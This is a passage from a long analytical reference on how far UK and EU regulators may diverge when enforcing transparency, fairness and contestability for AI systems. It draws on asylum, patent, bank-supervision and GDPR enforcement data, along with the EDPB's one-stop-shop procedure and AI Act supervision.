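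Hiring has no ombudsman. A candidate who suspects that a hiring model discriminated against her can go to an employment tribunal, but if the model misread her CV, data protection law may be her only route. Five regulators can therefore all endorse contestability while leaving people with very different chances of challenging a decision. A study that compares regulators' decisions would miss this divergence, because a regulator with no complaints role produces no decisions to compare.

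The ICO accepts individual complaints but may not investigate them in detail. It received 42,881 in 2024–25, about 8% more than the year before, according to Osborne Clarke's *Data protection and privacy regulation*. The law requires it to investigate each complaint only to the appropriate extent, and the Court of Appeal has confirmed that it has broad discretion to decide what is appropriate (ICO, 2025). *UK privacy regulator adopts risk-based triage for data protection complaints* (Boguslawski and Figueiredo, 2026) reports that a new framework makes investigations less likely and lets case officers archive lower-risk complaints. Critics have threatened legal action and compared the new approach to a "digital bin", according to Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026).

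The ICO gives priority to complaints that involve serious harm or large numbers of people, among other factors listed in Baker McKenzie's *ICO updates data protection complaints framework*. This makes sensible use of limited staff but works badly for AI. The applicant's complaint about her loan would look minor unless the same error affected thousands of people, and she has no way of knowing whether it did.

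### The case for several routes

Several routes can also protect people from one body's mistakes. If three routes each had an independent 40% chance of correcting a wrong refusal, an applicant who tried all three would have a 78% chance of getting it corrected (1 − 0.6³). The New York audit gives this argument some support, since state auditors found potential violations that the city had missed.

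The benefit is probably smaller in practice. All three routes depend largely on the bank's own records, and few people have the time or money to pursue them all. Each route also adds a chance of a wrong finding against the bank. If that chance were 5% per route, a bank that had done nothing wrong would lose at least once in about 14% of cases that went through all three (1 − 0.95³).

The routes are most useful when one supplies evidence for another. The applicant can use data protection law to find out which data the bank used and why it refused her, then take the answer to the ombudsman or the county court. The EU's AI Act contains a similar link. Under the amended text published by the Council of the EU (2026), equality bodies can obtain documents about an AI system through the market surveillance authority, which must request them from the company if necessary. An equality body could then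 investigate suspected discrimination that no single applicant could prove, provided its country has appointed such an authority.

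## How much inconsistency to expect for AI systems

Regulators have not yet decided enough matched AI cases to show how often they disagree, so an estimate has to rely on evidence from other fields. The figures here come from data protection and bank supervision, and also from asylum claims and patents, because national authorities decide large numbers of those two under broad standards.

The estimate is for regulators without strong coordination, meaning they share no training or handbook and no other body settles their disputes. It includes differences that separate statutes would justify, since a company that sells one lending model in several countries has to deal with those too.

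### Asylum claims under common rules

EU countries largely share a legal definition of who qualifies for protection, and each country's own authority applies it. The recognition rate is the share of decisions that grant refugee status or subsidiary protection. Subsidiary protection covers people who face serious harm but do not qualify as refugees. The EUAA, the EU's asylum agency, publishes these rates by nationality. The table gives examples from the first half of 2026.

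| Nationality | Country with a low rate | Country with a high rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian | Germany, 2% | Italy, 95% | 93 points |
| Syrian | Germany, 7% | Italy, 90% | 83 points |
| Somali | Netherlands, 21% | Spain, 98% | 77 points |
| Malian | France, 40% | Spain, 95% | 55 points |
| Afghan | Belgium, 39% | Austria, 82% | 43 points |
| Bangladeshi | Greece, under 1% | France, 12% | Over 11 points |

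Germany's and Italy's rates for Syrians differ by 83 percentage points, which would be the minimum share of cases they disagreed about if they judged the same applicants. They judge different applicants, however, and the EUAA warns that people of one nationality may have different profiles in each receiving country, and that a gap in rates does not by itself prove that authorities decide differently. A country that postponed its difficult files would also report a misleading rate.

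Definitions matter too, as Barros Simões (2026) points out in *Asylum statistics and the need for protection in Europe*. The Brussels Times' *EU asylum approvals fall 18% as humanitarian protection rises* (2026) reports a 92% approval rate for Venezuelans in 2025, while the EU agency reports 3% for the first half of 2026. The periods differ, but most of the gap is almost certainly because the newspaper's figure includes protection under national humanitarian rules.

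The gaps are small where most claims are clearly weak, as with Bangladeshis, but can become very large when the facts change. Across Europe, the recognition rate for Syrians fell from 90% in 2024 to 19% in early 2026, after the Assad government collapsed and each authority had to judge for itself how safe Syria had become. Rates can also change within months. Greece recognised 94% of Afghan applicants between September and November 2025, according to the EUAA, but 69% in the first half of 2026.

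An asylum authority applies a broad standard to one person's account, much as a regulator does when somebody complains about an AI decision. However, asylum decisions are under far more political pressure, and applicants differ more than copies of a software product do. The asylum figures therefore show how far authorities can diverge under a common law, but they are a poor guide to how much inconsistency is typical for AI.

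### Patent offices and the same invention

Patents come much closer to matched cases. De Rassenfosse, Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Low-quality Patents in the Eye of the Beholder*, followed 408,133 inventions for which applicants sought patents between 2000 and 2006. At least two of the Chinese, European, Japanese, Korean and American patent offices had examined each invention. A patent office must decide whether an invention is new and whether it would have been obvious to a skilled person, and "obvious" is about as open-ended as "fair".

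The offices reached conflicting decisions on 31.3% of the inventions. In 27.7% of cases involving only two offices, one granted the patent and the other refused it.

To explain the conflicts, de Rassenfosse and colleagues gave each invention an unobserved merit, *c*, and each office a standard, *s*. For an otherwise average application, the chance of a grant is

Φ(c − s),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The estimated standards were 0 for China, which served as the reference point, 0.90 for the United States, 1.21 for Korea, 1.84 for Europe and 2.40 for Japan. The table applies the formula to three imaginary inventions.

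| Invention | Merit | Chance of an American grant | Chance of a Japanese grant | Chance the two offices disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | −2.00 | 0.2% | Almost 0% | 0.2% |
| Midway between the two standards | 1.65 | 77% | 23% | 65% |
| Strong | 5.00 | Almost 100% | 99.5% | 0.5% |

The two offices almost never disagree about a clear case but usually disagree about one that falls between their standards. Their overall rate of disagreement therefore depends heavily on how many of the cases are borderline.

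About two-thirds of the conflicts (20.8% of all inventions) were consistent with each patent office applying its own standard. In the rest (10.5%), at least one office seems to have departed from its standard. Differences between the offices' standards therefore mattered more than inconsistency within each office, whereas most of the variation among American bank examiners was within each agency. AI regulators will probably be more like the patent offices, because they have separate laws and no common rating manual.

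*Why Patent Applications Fail* (Van Pottelsberghe and Petit, 2026) covers 1,530 inventions at the European, Japanese and American patent offices. All three offices granted 41% of them, and none granted 13%. The other 46% had mixed results. Each mixed result means that two of the three pairs of offices disagreed, so on average a pair disagreed on about 31% of the inventions. These figures overstate the disagreement, since an applicant may give up before the office has decided anything.

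But applicants had probably abandoned a third of the failed applications for economic reasons, such as running out of money. Removing a third of the disagreements leaves about 20%. The true figure may be lower, because van Pottelsberghe and Petit found that such withdrawals were more common when another office had granted the patent.

Patent examiners assess technical products from written files, much as AI regulators would. But examiners also have specialist training and many earlier cases to follow, and patent offices sometimes share search reports. AI regulators have few of these advantages. The patent rate also averages clear inventions with doubtful ones, so 20% to 28% is probably too low an estimate of inconsistency for borderline AI conduct.

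### Legal experts judging AI systems

Two small studies asked people to apply AI law itself. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems, and instructed it to make some of them breach the EU's AI Act. Three legal experts from a team of six then rated each excerpt from 1 to 5 for how likely the system was to comply with a particular article.

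The experts' agreement was 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One expert tended to score about 0.9 points low and another 0.6 points high, and without these two the figure rises to 0.79. The experts disagreed most about the risk management of a credit-scoring system, which received scores of 1, 5 and 5.

The experts were lawyers, law graduates and a law student, so experienced regulators might agree more. But the experts had attended the same training session and read the same documents. Regulators who collect their own evidence will have more to disagree about.

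In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026), five experts classified two systems under the AI Act. All five considered a hiring tool high-risk. For a segmentation tool, three chose high-risk, one thought the Act prohibited it and one could not tell. Seven of the ten possible pairs of experts therefore disagreed on the second tool, or three of six without the undecided expert. Two experts commented that the documentation alone was not enough to apply the rule on biometric categorisation that determined the answer, so missing facts caused some of the disagreement.

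### An estimate for each stage

GDPR enforcement offers a starting point for estimating how often regulators will differ on whether to act. Even after a generous allowance for different ways of counting cases, the Slovak authority fined nearly four times as often as the Polish one. To illustrate a similar gap, if one authority acted on 60% of well-founded complaints and another on 15%, they would treat at least 45% of those complaints differently. Most pairs of authorities should be closer than that.

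A joint exercise in 2025 gives a similar figure. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) describes how 32 authorities used a common questionnaire to examine whether organisations delete people's data when they should. Nine authorities ran formal investigations and 23 began by gathering facts, so two authorities picked at random would have taken different approaches 42% of the time. Their findings are harder to compare because each authority chose which organisations to examine. The Danish authority questioned online casinos, while the Estonian and Greek ones questioned retailers with loyalty schemes.

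Under the contestability principle, some regulators cannot act on an individual's complaint. Of the ICO, the FCA, the CMA, Ofcom and the EHRC, only the ICO decides such complaints, so four of the ten possible pairs of these regulators differ whatever the facts of the complaint.

Bank ratings are the best guide to how often regulators would disagree about borderline conduct by AI systems. Federal supervisors made 1.6 times as many downgrades as state supervisors, and the Federal Reserve made 2.7 times as many as the state supervisors it alternated with. Suppose the stricter of two AI regulators finds a breach in half of borderline cases, and the other finds fewer by one of these ratios. They would disagree in at least 19% of borderline cases at the lower ratio and at least 31% at the higher one. The figure could approach 50% if the more lenient regulator sometimes objected to conduct that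 the stricter one accepted.

The Clearview decisions suggest that regulators who agree that a company flagrantly broke the law will often disagree about whether to fine it. The amounts can also differ. The final WhatsApp fine was 4.5 to 7.5 times the original proposal, partly because the EDPB found additional breaches. These ratios apply only to regulators with similar maximum fines. DLA Piper puts the penalty under New York City's hiring law at up to $1,500 per violation per day, whereas the CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

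The evidence on appeals is the weakest. The Brussels Times reports that 21% of final asylum decisions after an appeal or review in 2025 were positive. If courts in two countries each independently overturned a fifth of regulators' decisions, they would overturn only one of two decisions 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). Asylum appeals may involve new evidence about the applicant, so the comparison with AI is loose.

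The ranges in the table are this reference's own judgement. Except in the row on fine size, each range is the chance that two randomly chosen regulators would differ on the same facts. Confidence is medium where regulators have made closely comparable decisions under the same principle or a related right, and low where the estimate is based mainly on analogy. No estimate merits high confidence. The table combines disagreements about what the principle means with disagreements about whether it was breached, because published decisions seldom separate the two.

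| Stage | Transparency | Fairness | Contestability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to act | 30–45%. GDPR activity and the 2025 erasure exercise. Medium | 35–50%. GDPR activity and the New York audit reviews. Low | 40–50%. Powers of five British regulators. Low |
| Breach, flagrant conduct | 0–10%. Clearview. Medium | 0–15%. Clearview, a looser match. Low | 0–15%. Analogy with Clearview. Low |
| Breach, borderline conduct | 15–35%. WhatsApp's privacy notice, bank ratings and patents. Medium | 30–50%. Bank ratings and conflicting tests of the loan model. Low | 20–40%. Bank ratings and the AI Act experts. Low |
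| Whether to fine, once both find a breach | 30–50%. Clearview. Medium | 30–50%. Analogy with Clearview. Low | 30–50%. Analogy with Clearview. Low |
| Higher fine divided by lower | 2–8 times. WhatsApp and Clearview. Medium | 2–10 times. WhatsApp, widened because the harm is harder to count. Low | 2–10 times. WhatsApp, widened for the same reason. Low |
| Whether the decision survives in court | 20–35%. Asylum appeals, narrowed because the CJEU has ruled on explanations. Low | 20–40%. Asylum appeals. Low |

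### How disagreements compound

A company or complainant goes through all these stages in turn. If two regulators agree on whether a breach occurred with probability 0.9 and on whether to impose a fine with probability 0.6, and these agreements are independent, they agree on both in 54% of cases (0.9 × 0.6).

The decisions to find a breach and to impose a fine are probably not independent. A more serious case makes a breach easier to recognise and a fine easier to justify. A strict regulator is also likely to be strict at both stages, and a regulator that has read another's decision may copy both the finding and the penalty.

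With only two stages, this makes little difference. The regulators agree on fining in 60% of cases, so they can agree on both questions in at most 60%. They disagree on breach in 10% of cases and on fining in 40%, so even if those cases never overlap, they agree on both questions in 50%.

Adding more stages makes the estimate much less certain. Suppose the regulators also agree on whether to act with probability 0.6 and get the same result in court with probability 0.7. Multiplying all four probabilities gives a 23% chance that they match at every stage, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0% to 60%, depending on how the stages are connected.

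Multiplying the stages together also hides how often regulators agree only because neither acts. Suppose two regulators each act on 30% of complaints like the loan applicant's, find a breach in half of those, and impose a fine for half of the breaches. Each fines the bank in 7.5% of cases. If they decide independently, one will fine the bank and the other won't in only 14% of cases (2 × 0.075 × 0.925). The bank can reasonably call that predictable, but the regulators agree mainly because both usually do nothing, which is little help to the applicant.

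### Which principle should diverge most

When conduct is borderline, regulators are likely to disagree most about fairness, then contestability, then transparency. Two equally strict regulators with the same evidence could reach opposite conclusions about whether the loan model is fair if one compares approval rates and the other compares error rates.

Contestability falls in between, because an inspector can measure how much human review the refusals receive, but regulators may still disagree about how much is enough.

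Some transparency duties are close to rules, especially the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, examined 12 tools that help companies check how the Act applies to them. Nine covered the article on disclosure to the public. Only four or five covered each of the more demanding duties for high-risk systems, which include human oversight and transparency towards the businesses that use a system. Tao and colleagues suggest that a few questions cannot establish whether a company meets these duties, because that requires evidence about how the organisation works. Regulators will therefore probably agree more readily on whether an AI label is missing than on whether an explanation is inadequate.

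The experts' ratings of fictional systems only weakly support the ranking. Marino and colleagues found that the experts disagreed most about data governance, which includes checking data for bias. But the experts disagreed almost as much about accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the test did not cover the Act's article on transparency.

The record may seem to contradict the ranking, because regulators have argued openly about transparency, as in the WhatsApp case, but have issued hardly any comparable decisions on whether an AI system is fair. A critic could add that most disagreement about fairness comes from differences between statutes, and that two authorities enforcing the same statute might disagree no more over a lending model than over a privacy notice.

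Without statutory differences, the lower end of the range for fairness should fall to about 20%, which overlaps with the range for transparency. But a common statute does not guarantee a common test. The ICO lets each organisation choose its measure of fairness, and the FTC reversed its reading of an unchanged law within four years. The shortage of fairness decisions is also weak evidence that regulators agree, since a regulator can read a privacy notice in an afternoon but needs thousands of loan decisions to test a model for fairness.

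The ranking changes at the first stage, which is whether a regulator acts at all. Contestability should diverge most there, because several regulators have no power to decide an individual's complaint.

### Why AI may differ from the baseline

Regulators will probably disagree more than the baseline about new technology, because they have few earlier decisions to follow and the facts keep changing, as they did for Syrian asylum seekers. Scarce expertise also increases disagreement. In New York, the city agency found far fewer problems in the bias audits than the state did, and it had not consulted its own technology office. Competing definitions add further disagreement, which more experience and expertise will not remove.

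Other features of AI reduce disagreement. Companies often sell the same product in many countries, so regulators may be able to examine the same system, as they did with Clearview. A supplier can also give every regulator the same technical file, but this helps little when the file omits the decisive fact, as it did for the experts who classified the segmentation tool.

The same product can also have different effects in different countries. Suppose the bank uses its loan model in a second country, where 60% of group A and 50% of group B would repay. If the error rates stay the same, the model will approve 56% of group A and 50% of group B. The ratio of these approval rates is 0.89, so the model passes the four-fifths screen, which it failed in the first country with a ratio of 0.79. Two regulators could therefore apply the same test correctly to the same model and reach opposite results.

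The upper half of each range is the better guide for a new kind of system that few regulators understand. The lower half suits a widely sold product with complete documentation, especially if one regulator has already published a detailed decision about it.

### What would show the estimate wrong

One test of the 30% to 45% estimate is already under way. According to the EDPB's *CEF 2026* (2026), 25 authorities are examining how organisations meet the GDPR's transparency duties during 2026, some through enforcement and others through fact-finding, and the board will publish a joint report. If all but two authorities chose the same approach, the rate of disagreement would be about 15%, and the estimate would look too high. The results will be less informative about findings of breach if the authorities again choose different organisations.

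Matched decisions on borderline AI systems would test the fairness range. Suppose any two regulators disagree 40% of the time and each has the same chance, *p*, of finding a breach. Then 2p(1 − p) = 0.4, so *p* is 0.72 or 0.28. Five independent regulators would be unanimous 20% of the time (0.72⁵ + 0.28⁵), so one unanimous result would be weak evidence against the range. Three unanimous results in a row would happen less than 1% of the time at that rate of disagreement, so they would be good evidence that the range is too high.

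The estimate for fines would be too high if regulators with similar legal maximums usually imposed fines within a factor of two of each other for the same conduct, and too low if their fines often differed by more than a factor of ten. The ranking would be wrong if regulators that assessed the same borderline systems under all three principles disagreed most about transparency. The row on whether to act will be the hardest for outsiders to check, because regulators would first have to publish the complaints they closed without a decision.

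## Giving one body the final word

The most direct way to stop regulators from contradicting each other is to let one body decide for all of them. The GDPR partly does this by giving one authority the lead in each cross-border case and letting the EDPB settle disputes. The euro area went further in 2014, when the European Central Bank (ECB) took over supervision of large banks from national authorities.

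### From complaint to final decision

Suppose a lender based in Dublin uses a model to refuse a loan to a woman in Vienna, and she complains to the Austrian data protection authority. That authority passes her complaint to the Irish authority, which leads the case because the lender's main establishment is in Ireland.

The Irish authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. An objection must be "relevant and reasoned", which means it must identify what is wrong with the draft and show what risk this poses to people's rights. The draft binds all the authorities if none of them objects. If one does, the Irish authority can revise the draft and give the others two more weeks to respond, or it can refer the dispute to the EDPB.

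Once the board's chair and the lead authority agree that the file is complete, the board has one month to decide by a two-thirds majority, as EDPB (2026) explains in a decision about the Belgian public broadcaster VRT. The chair can add a second month. If two thirds of the members still do not agree, the board can decide by a simple majority during the following two weeks.

The Irish authority then has a month to adopt a final decision that follows the board's, and the lender can challenge that final decision in the Irish courts. If the complaint is to be dismissed, the Austrian authority adopts the decision instead, so that the applicant can challenge it in the Austrian courts.

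The board rules only on the disputed points and relies largely on the file the lead authority compiled, but it can still settle a question of law for every country. Shortly before the GDPR took effect, Meta changed its terms of service and argued that personalised advertising was now part of its contract with users, so it did not need their consent. The Irish authority's draft accepted this argument. Other authorities objected, the board overruled Ireland, and Ireland fined Meta €390 million, according to Zhou (2025), in *From Data Processing to Artificial Intelligence*.

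### How often the board votes, and how long cases take

By July 2026 the board had settled only ten disputes of this kind, nine of them between 2020 and 2023. The EDPB's *Register of final one-stop-shop decisions* has 1,166 entries, so fewer than one case in a hundred reached a vote.

The board adopted no binding decisions in 2024 or 2025. The EDPB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) treats this as progress in building consensus. Authorities still had plenty of joint work. According to Mondaq, they started 1,299 one-stop-shop procedures in 2025, up from 982 in 2024.

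Disputes may be rare because regulators agree, or because authorities with few staff don't object. The count of binding decisions also lags behind the disputes. Austria lodged its objection in the VRT case in September 2025, but the board reported no binding decisions that year. Most cross-border cases are routine, while seven of the nine earlier votes concerned Meta, its subsidiaries or TikTok. A low overall rate of disputes is therefore little help in predicting how regulators would handle a new and controversial AI system.

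The table compares the durations of two disputes.

| Stage | WhatsApp | VRT |
|---|---|---|
| From the start of the case to a draft decision | 24 months | About four years |
| From the draft or objection to the board's decision | About seven months | Eight months |
| From the board's decision to a final decision | Three weeks | None yet, because Belgium had to write a new draft |
| Court ruling on whether the company broke the law | None after more than four years | None |

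The board's vote accounts for little of the delay. In the VRT case, the board decided 58 days after it had a complete file. The Austrian authority received the complaint in August 2021 but did not transfer it to Belgium until 2023, according to a timeline from the Belgian DPA.

### A dispute about whether to act

The VRT decision extended the board's influence to the first stage of enforcement, where a regulator decides whether to take up a case. The campaign group noyb had filed hundreds of complaints about cookie banners, including one on behalf of a person who had visited VRT's website. The Belgian authority proposed to dismiss that complaint as an abuse of the right to complain, without examining the banner. A Belgian court had annulled one of the authority's earlier decisions in a very similar case for failing to find such an abuse. The Austrian authority objected, but the Belgian authority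 kept its position because Belgian and Austrian courts had ruled differently on the question.

VRT argued that the EDPB had no power to intervene because the authorities did not disagree about whether a company had broken the law. The board replied that it can review any action an authority plans to take in a disputed case, including a dismissal. According to its summary (EDPB, 2026), the board found no proof of abuse and told Belgium to assess the complaint on its merits.

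This is useful because regulators probably differ a great deal in which complaints they take up. But the board can correct a refusal to act only if the case crosses a border and another authority objects. If the Belgian authority had dismissed a Belgian's complaint about a purely Belgian website, the board could not have intervened. The Belgian authority has to follow the board, but a Belgian court that has already ruled the other way may review its final decision. If the court still disagrees, it can ask the CJEU to settle the question.

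### What changes in April 2027

The GDPR sets deadlines for the end of a cross-border case but few for the beginning. Regulation 2025/2518 *laying down additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (European Parliament and Council, 2025) fills most of that gap. It entered into force in January 2026 and will apply from 2 April 2027 (Pingen, 2026, *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints*).

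| Step | Limit under the GDPR | Limit for cases opened after 2 April 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the complaint to the likely lead authority | None fixed | Six weeks |
| Confirm which authority leads | None fixed | Six weeks |
| Send the other authorities a summary of the key issues | No such step | Three months from confirmation |
| Send them a draft decision | None fixed | 15 months from confirmation, plus up to 12 in complex cases |
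| Object to the draft | Four weeks | Four weeks |
| Adopt the final decision if nobody objects | None fixed | One month |

A complex complaint could therefore still take about 30 months to reach a draft. Simple cases have a 12-month limit and skip the summary, unless another authority objects to the shortcut.

An authority can still make a valid decision after missing a deadline, but a court deciding whether the authority neglected a complaint must take the missed deadline into account. If the lead authority extends its deadline and then misses it, another authority that had warned of an urgent need to act can impose provisional measures in its own country. Under the GDPR, such measures last at most three months.

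An early discussion of the investigation's scope is the change most likely to reduce divergence. The other authorities will have four weeks to comment on the lead authority's summary. If they cannot agree on the scope of a case that began with a complaint, the lead authority must ask the board for an urgent binding decision. Once the authorities have settled the scope, they normally cannot object to it at the end of the investigation. Like the referrals planned for Britain's financial ombudsman, this process should prevent a later contradiction by getting an early answer from another body.

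The duty to ask the board would not have helped in the WhatsApp case, where German authorities objected that Ireland's inquiry was too narrow. The duty applies only to cases that begin with a complaint, and Ireland had opened the inquiry on its own initiative. According to the European Parliament's *Further specifying procedural rules*, Parliament had wanted to let authorities also take other early disagreements to the board and formally ask a lead authority to open an investigation.

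The Regulation may also reduce the number of rulings on what the law means. If a company stops an alleged breach of someone's rights, the authority can close the complaint unless the complainant objects within four weeks. The other authorities cannot object to a draft that closes a case this way. Suppose the Dublin lender at first refuses to explain its decision, then sends the applicant a good explanation. She quickly gets what she wanted, but nobody decides whether the lender's first reply was lawful, and the next applicant may have to bring the same complaint. The lead authority can still open a wider investigation if it suspects a recurring problem.

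The campaign group EDRi argues in *A missed opportunity for enforcement* (2025) that the new law may entrench old problems. Matheson's *GDPR Procedural Regulation* points out that the new rules also leave purely domestic cases to national procedures. The new deadlines will not apply, for example, to a Spanish customer's complaint about a Spanish bank.

### The courts can overrule the board

The board has the final word among the authorities, but judges can overturn its decisions. According to the CJEU's press release *GDPR* (2026), WhatsApp tried to contest the board's decision that led to its €225 million fine. In December 2022 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, refused to hear the case. The court considered the board's decision an intermediate step and said WhatsApp could challenge only Ireland's final decision, in a national court.

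The CJEU disagreed in *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* (2026). It reasoned that the board's decision binds the authorities and leaves them no discretion over whether WhatsApp broke the law, so the decision affects the company directly. The General Court must now consider the merits, more than seven years after Ireland opened its inquiry.

Direct challenges should eventually make the law more uniform. An EU court's judgment on the meaning of transparency would guide authorities throughout the EU, whereas an Irish court's would not bind judges in other countries. Until an EU court rules, though, authorities cannot be sure that it will uphold the board's interpretation. Companies have challenged seven of the nine decisions the board adopted between 2020 and 2023, according to the litigation table in the EDPB's annual report.

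National authorities can sue the European Data Protection Board. The Irish authority did so after the board told it to investigate Meta's use of data further, arguing that the board had exceeded its powers. The General Court rejected this argument in January 2025. PPC Land notes that one of the complaints behind the dispute dated from 25 May 2018, the first day the GDPR applied.

### ChatGPT, Meta and DeepSeek

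Generative AI was a difficult test for the one-stop-shop because some companies had no European base when they launched their products. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it released ChatGPT in November 2022, so each country's regulator could act alone, as with Clearview.

Italy acted first. On 20 March 2023, a fault let some OpenAI users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, the Italian authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI suspended the service in Italy. The authority lifted its order in April on condition that the company made changes. Within weeks, OpenAI had introduced a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

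The investigation continued, and in November 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that OpenAI had no valid legal basis for training on personal data, had not told people enough about it, and had failed to report the March 2023 breach or check users' ages.

By then OpenAI had an Irish subsidiary, which it had set up four days after the data breach. On 15 February 2024 the Irish authority recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's European establishment. In March 2026 a Rome court annulled the fine because Italy had lost its power to decide the case on the day of that recognition.

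The court relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion that a case moves to the new lead authority if the company's main establishment changes before a final decision. The Italian authority argued that the one-stop-shop covered only continuing breaches, and that Italy could still punish breaches that had ended before OpenAI's Irish company existed. PPC Land reports that the court rejected this distinction because a judge would have to examine the breach itself to decide who could investigate it.

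The court had a point about certainty, but its interpretation lets a company move its case by opening an office elsewhere during an investigation. A rule that fixed the responsible authority when formal proceedings began would be equally clear. Under that rule, Italy would have kept the case, because it had notified OpenAI of its proceedings 20 days before Ireland recognised the subsidiary. The drawback is that if several countries opened proceedings at once, each would keep its own case.

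No judge has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law. After the judgment, the Italian authority said it needed to see the court's reasons before considering an appeal, and the court published them in May. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* ends with the annulment and lists no appeal.

Other authorities that had opened investigations into OpenAI transferred their files to Ireland. When the Rome court ruled, none had published a final decision about ChatGPT's launch. The one-stop-shop had therefore removed a possible conflict between national decisions but had not yet produced a common decision to replace the Italian one.

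It worked better for companies that already had a base in Ireland.

| Service | European base when regulators acted | What the authority did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | None, then Ireland | Italy blocked it and later fined OpenAI | OpenAI changed the service, and a court annulled the fine |
| Meta's AI training | Ireland | Ireland persuaded Meta to pause | No training on European users' public posts for almost a year |
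| Grok, the chatbot trained on posts from X | Ireland | Ireland applied to its High Court | X agreed to stop using European users' posts |
| DeepSeek | None | Italy blocked it | The block applies only in Italy |

In June 2024, Ireland paused Meta's plans in every EU and EEA country after one negotiation. During the pause, it asked the EDPB for an opinion on using personal data to develop AI models. The opinion, adopted that December, gave authorities a common method. They should examine case by case whether a model is anonymous. If a developer relies on a legitimate interest instead of consent, they should ask whether the interest is lawful, whether the developer needs the data, and whether people's rights outweigh it.

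Meta resumed training in May 2025 with clearer notices, an easier way to object and technical safeguards. The opinion left less room for disagreement, but two authorities could still follow its steps and weigh people's rights differently. If an authority does not follow such an opinion, another can ask the board for a binding decision.

The DeepSeek case shows the alternative. The Chinese company had no European establishment, so Italy could block it without waiting for other regulators, but could not protect people in other countries. Foreign companies without a European office can face action from every national authority, which gives them a reason to open one. Having an office also makes fines easier to collect. Clearview AI, which never opened one, has mostly ignored its fines.

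### Who has the final word under the AI Act

The AI Act has neither a lead authority nor an equivalent of the EDPB's binding vote. National market surveillance authorities enforce the rules on most AI systems, while the AI Office, part of the European Commission, is responsible for general-purpose models. The July 2026 amendments extended the AI Office's supervision to systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and to AI in the largest online platforms and search engines, with some exceptions for national authorities.

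The supervisor can therefore depend on who built the product.

| Product | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose AI model | AI Office |
| A chatbot built on that model by the same company | AI Office, with some exceptions |
| A credit-scoring tool built on that model by another company, for a bank | National authority, normally the financial supervisor |
| A bank's own scoring model, trained on its customers' records | National authority, normally the financial supervisor |

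The member states' representatives meet in the AI Board, which advises the Commission and national authorities but cannot overrule either. Countries had until August 2025 to appoint their authorities, but the Future of Privacy Forum found that several had still not done so in 2026.

The Commission can overrule one kind of national decision. Suppose the French authority finds that a scoring tool breaks the rules and orders its supplier to withdraw it, but the supplier does not comply. If France then bans the tool, it must inform the other countries and the Commission, which normally have three months to object. If nobody objects, the ban counts as justified. If a country objects, the Commission has six months to decide whether the ban is justified. A justified ban must take effect across the EU, and France must withdraw an unjustified one.

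This procedure covers bans and other restrictions on a product, but not fines. It also doesn't let one country reverse another's decision to do nothing. If France finds the tool acceptable, Germany can restrict it in Germany, and the dispute will reach the Commission. If Germany also does nothing, there is no decision to review. The Commission could take a country to court for failing to apply the Act, but that would be a slow way to deal with one scoring tool. Nobody has tested the procedure on credit scoring, since the main duties start in December 2027.

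Zhou expects the AI Act to inherit some of the GDPR's inconsistency, because both laws depend heavily on national authorities, but thinks central enforcement for general-purpose models may be more efficient. The comparison with the GDPR is also limited because the AI Office can investigate a developer directly, whereas the EDPB has to wait for authorities to disagree.

### What changed when the ECB took over large banks

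Banking offers better evidence about direct central supervision. In November 2014 the ECB began directly supervising the euro area's largest banks, generally those with assets above €30 billion. National supervisors kept day-to-day responsibility for smaller banks. The ECB uses joint teams that include national staff, but it makes the main decisions itself.

*Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) compares how different banks treated loans to the same company. Large banks often use their own models to estimate how likely a borrower is to default. The estimate affects the loan's risk weight, which determines how much capital the bank must hold against the loan. Because both banks are lending to the same company, its finances cannot explain why one bank rates it as safer than the other does.

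After the change, banks under the ECB had to hold more capital against loans to the same company than banks under national supervisors did. In a hypothetical case, a bank with a €10 million loan, a risk weight of 50% and a capital requirement of 8% must hold €400,000. If a stricter supervisor makes the bank raise the risk weight to 60%, it must hold €480,000 against the same loan.

National supervisors had also given larger banks preferential treatment, which the ECB removed. This fits American evidence that state supervisors were more lenient than federal ones, especially towards larger banks. A central supervisor seems less concerned with protecting large local banks.

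Haselmann and colleagues also found drawbacks to ECB supervision. Banks' risk estimates became more standardised but gave supervisors less information about borrowers. Particularly risky lending moved to smaller banks, which remained under national supervision. Companies that borrowed mainly from banks under the ECB had lower sales, employment and investment.

Large banks faced other new rules during the same period, so the ECB may not have caused the whole difference. Lending less also has benefits if some of the loans would have failed. The movement of risky loans is the most relevant finding for AI, because the AI Act also divides responsibility between a central body and national ones. If the AI Office were stricter, a developer might leave the riskiest uses of its model to smaller companies that answer to national authorities.

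Central supervision would not remove every difference, either, because examiners within one agency can still disagree, as the American bank ratings showed.

### What a single decision-maker costs

The first drawback is that enforcement depends on one authority's resources. Ireland's authority reported in DPC (2023) that ten companies accounted for 87% of the cross-border complaints it handled as lead. If it falls behind, people across Europe wait. Moving those companies elsewhere could make matters worse. According to PPC Land, Portugal's authority opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and issued two fines totalling €47,000. If a large AI company had its European headquarters in Lisbon, that authority would lead cases far beyond its usual workload.

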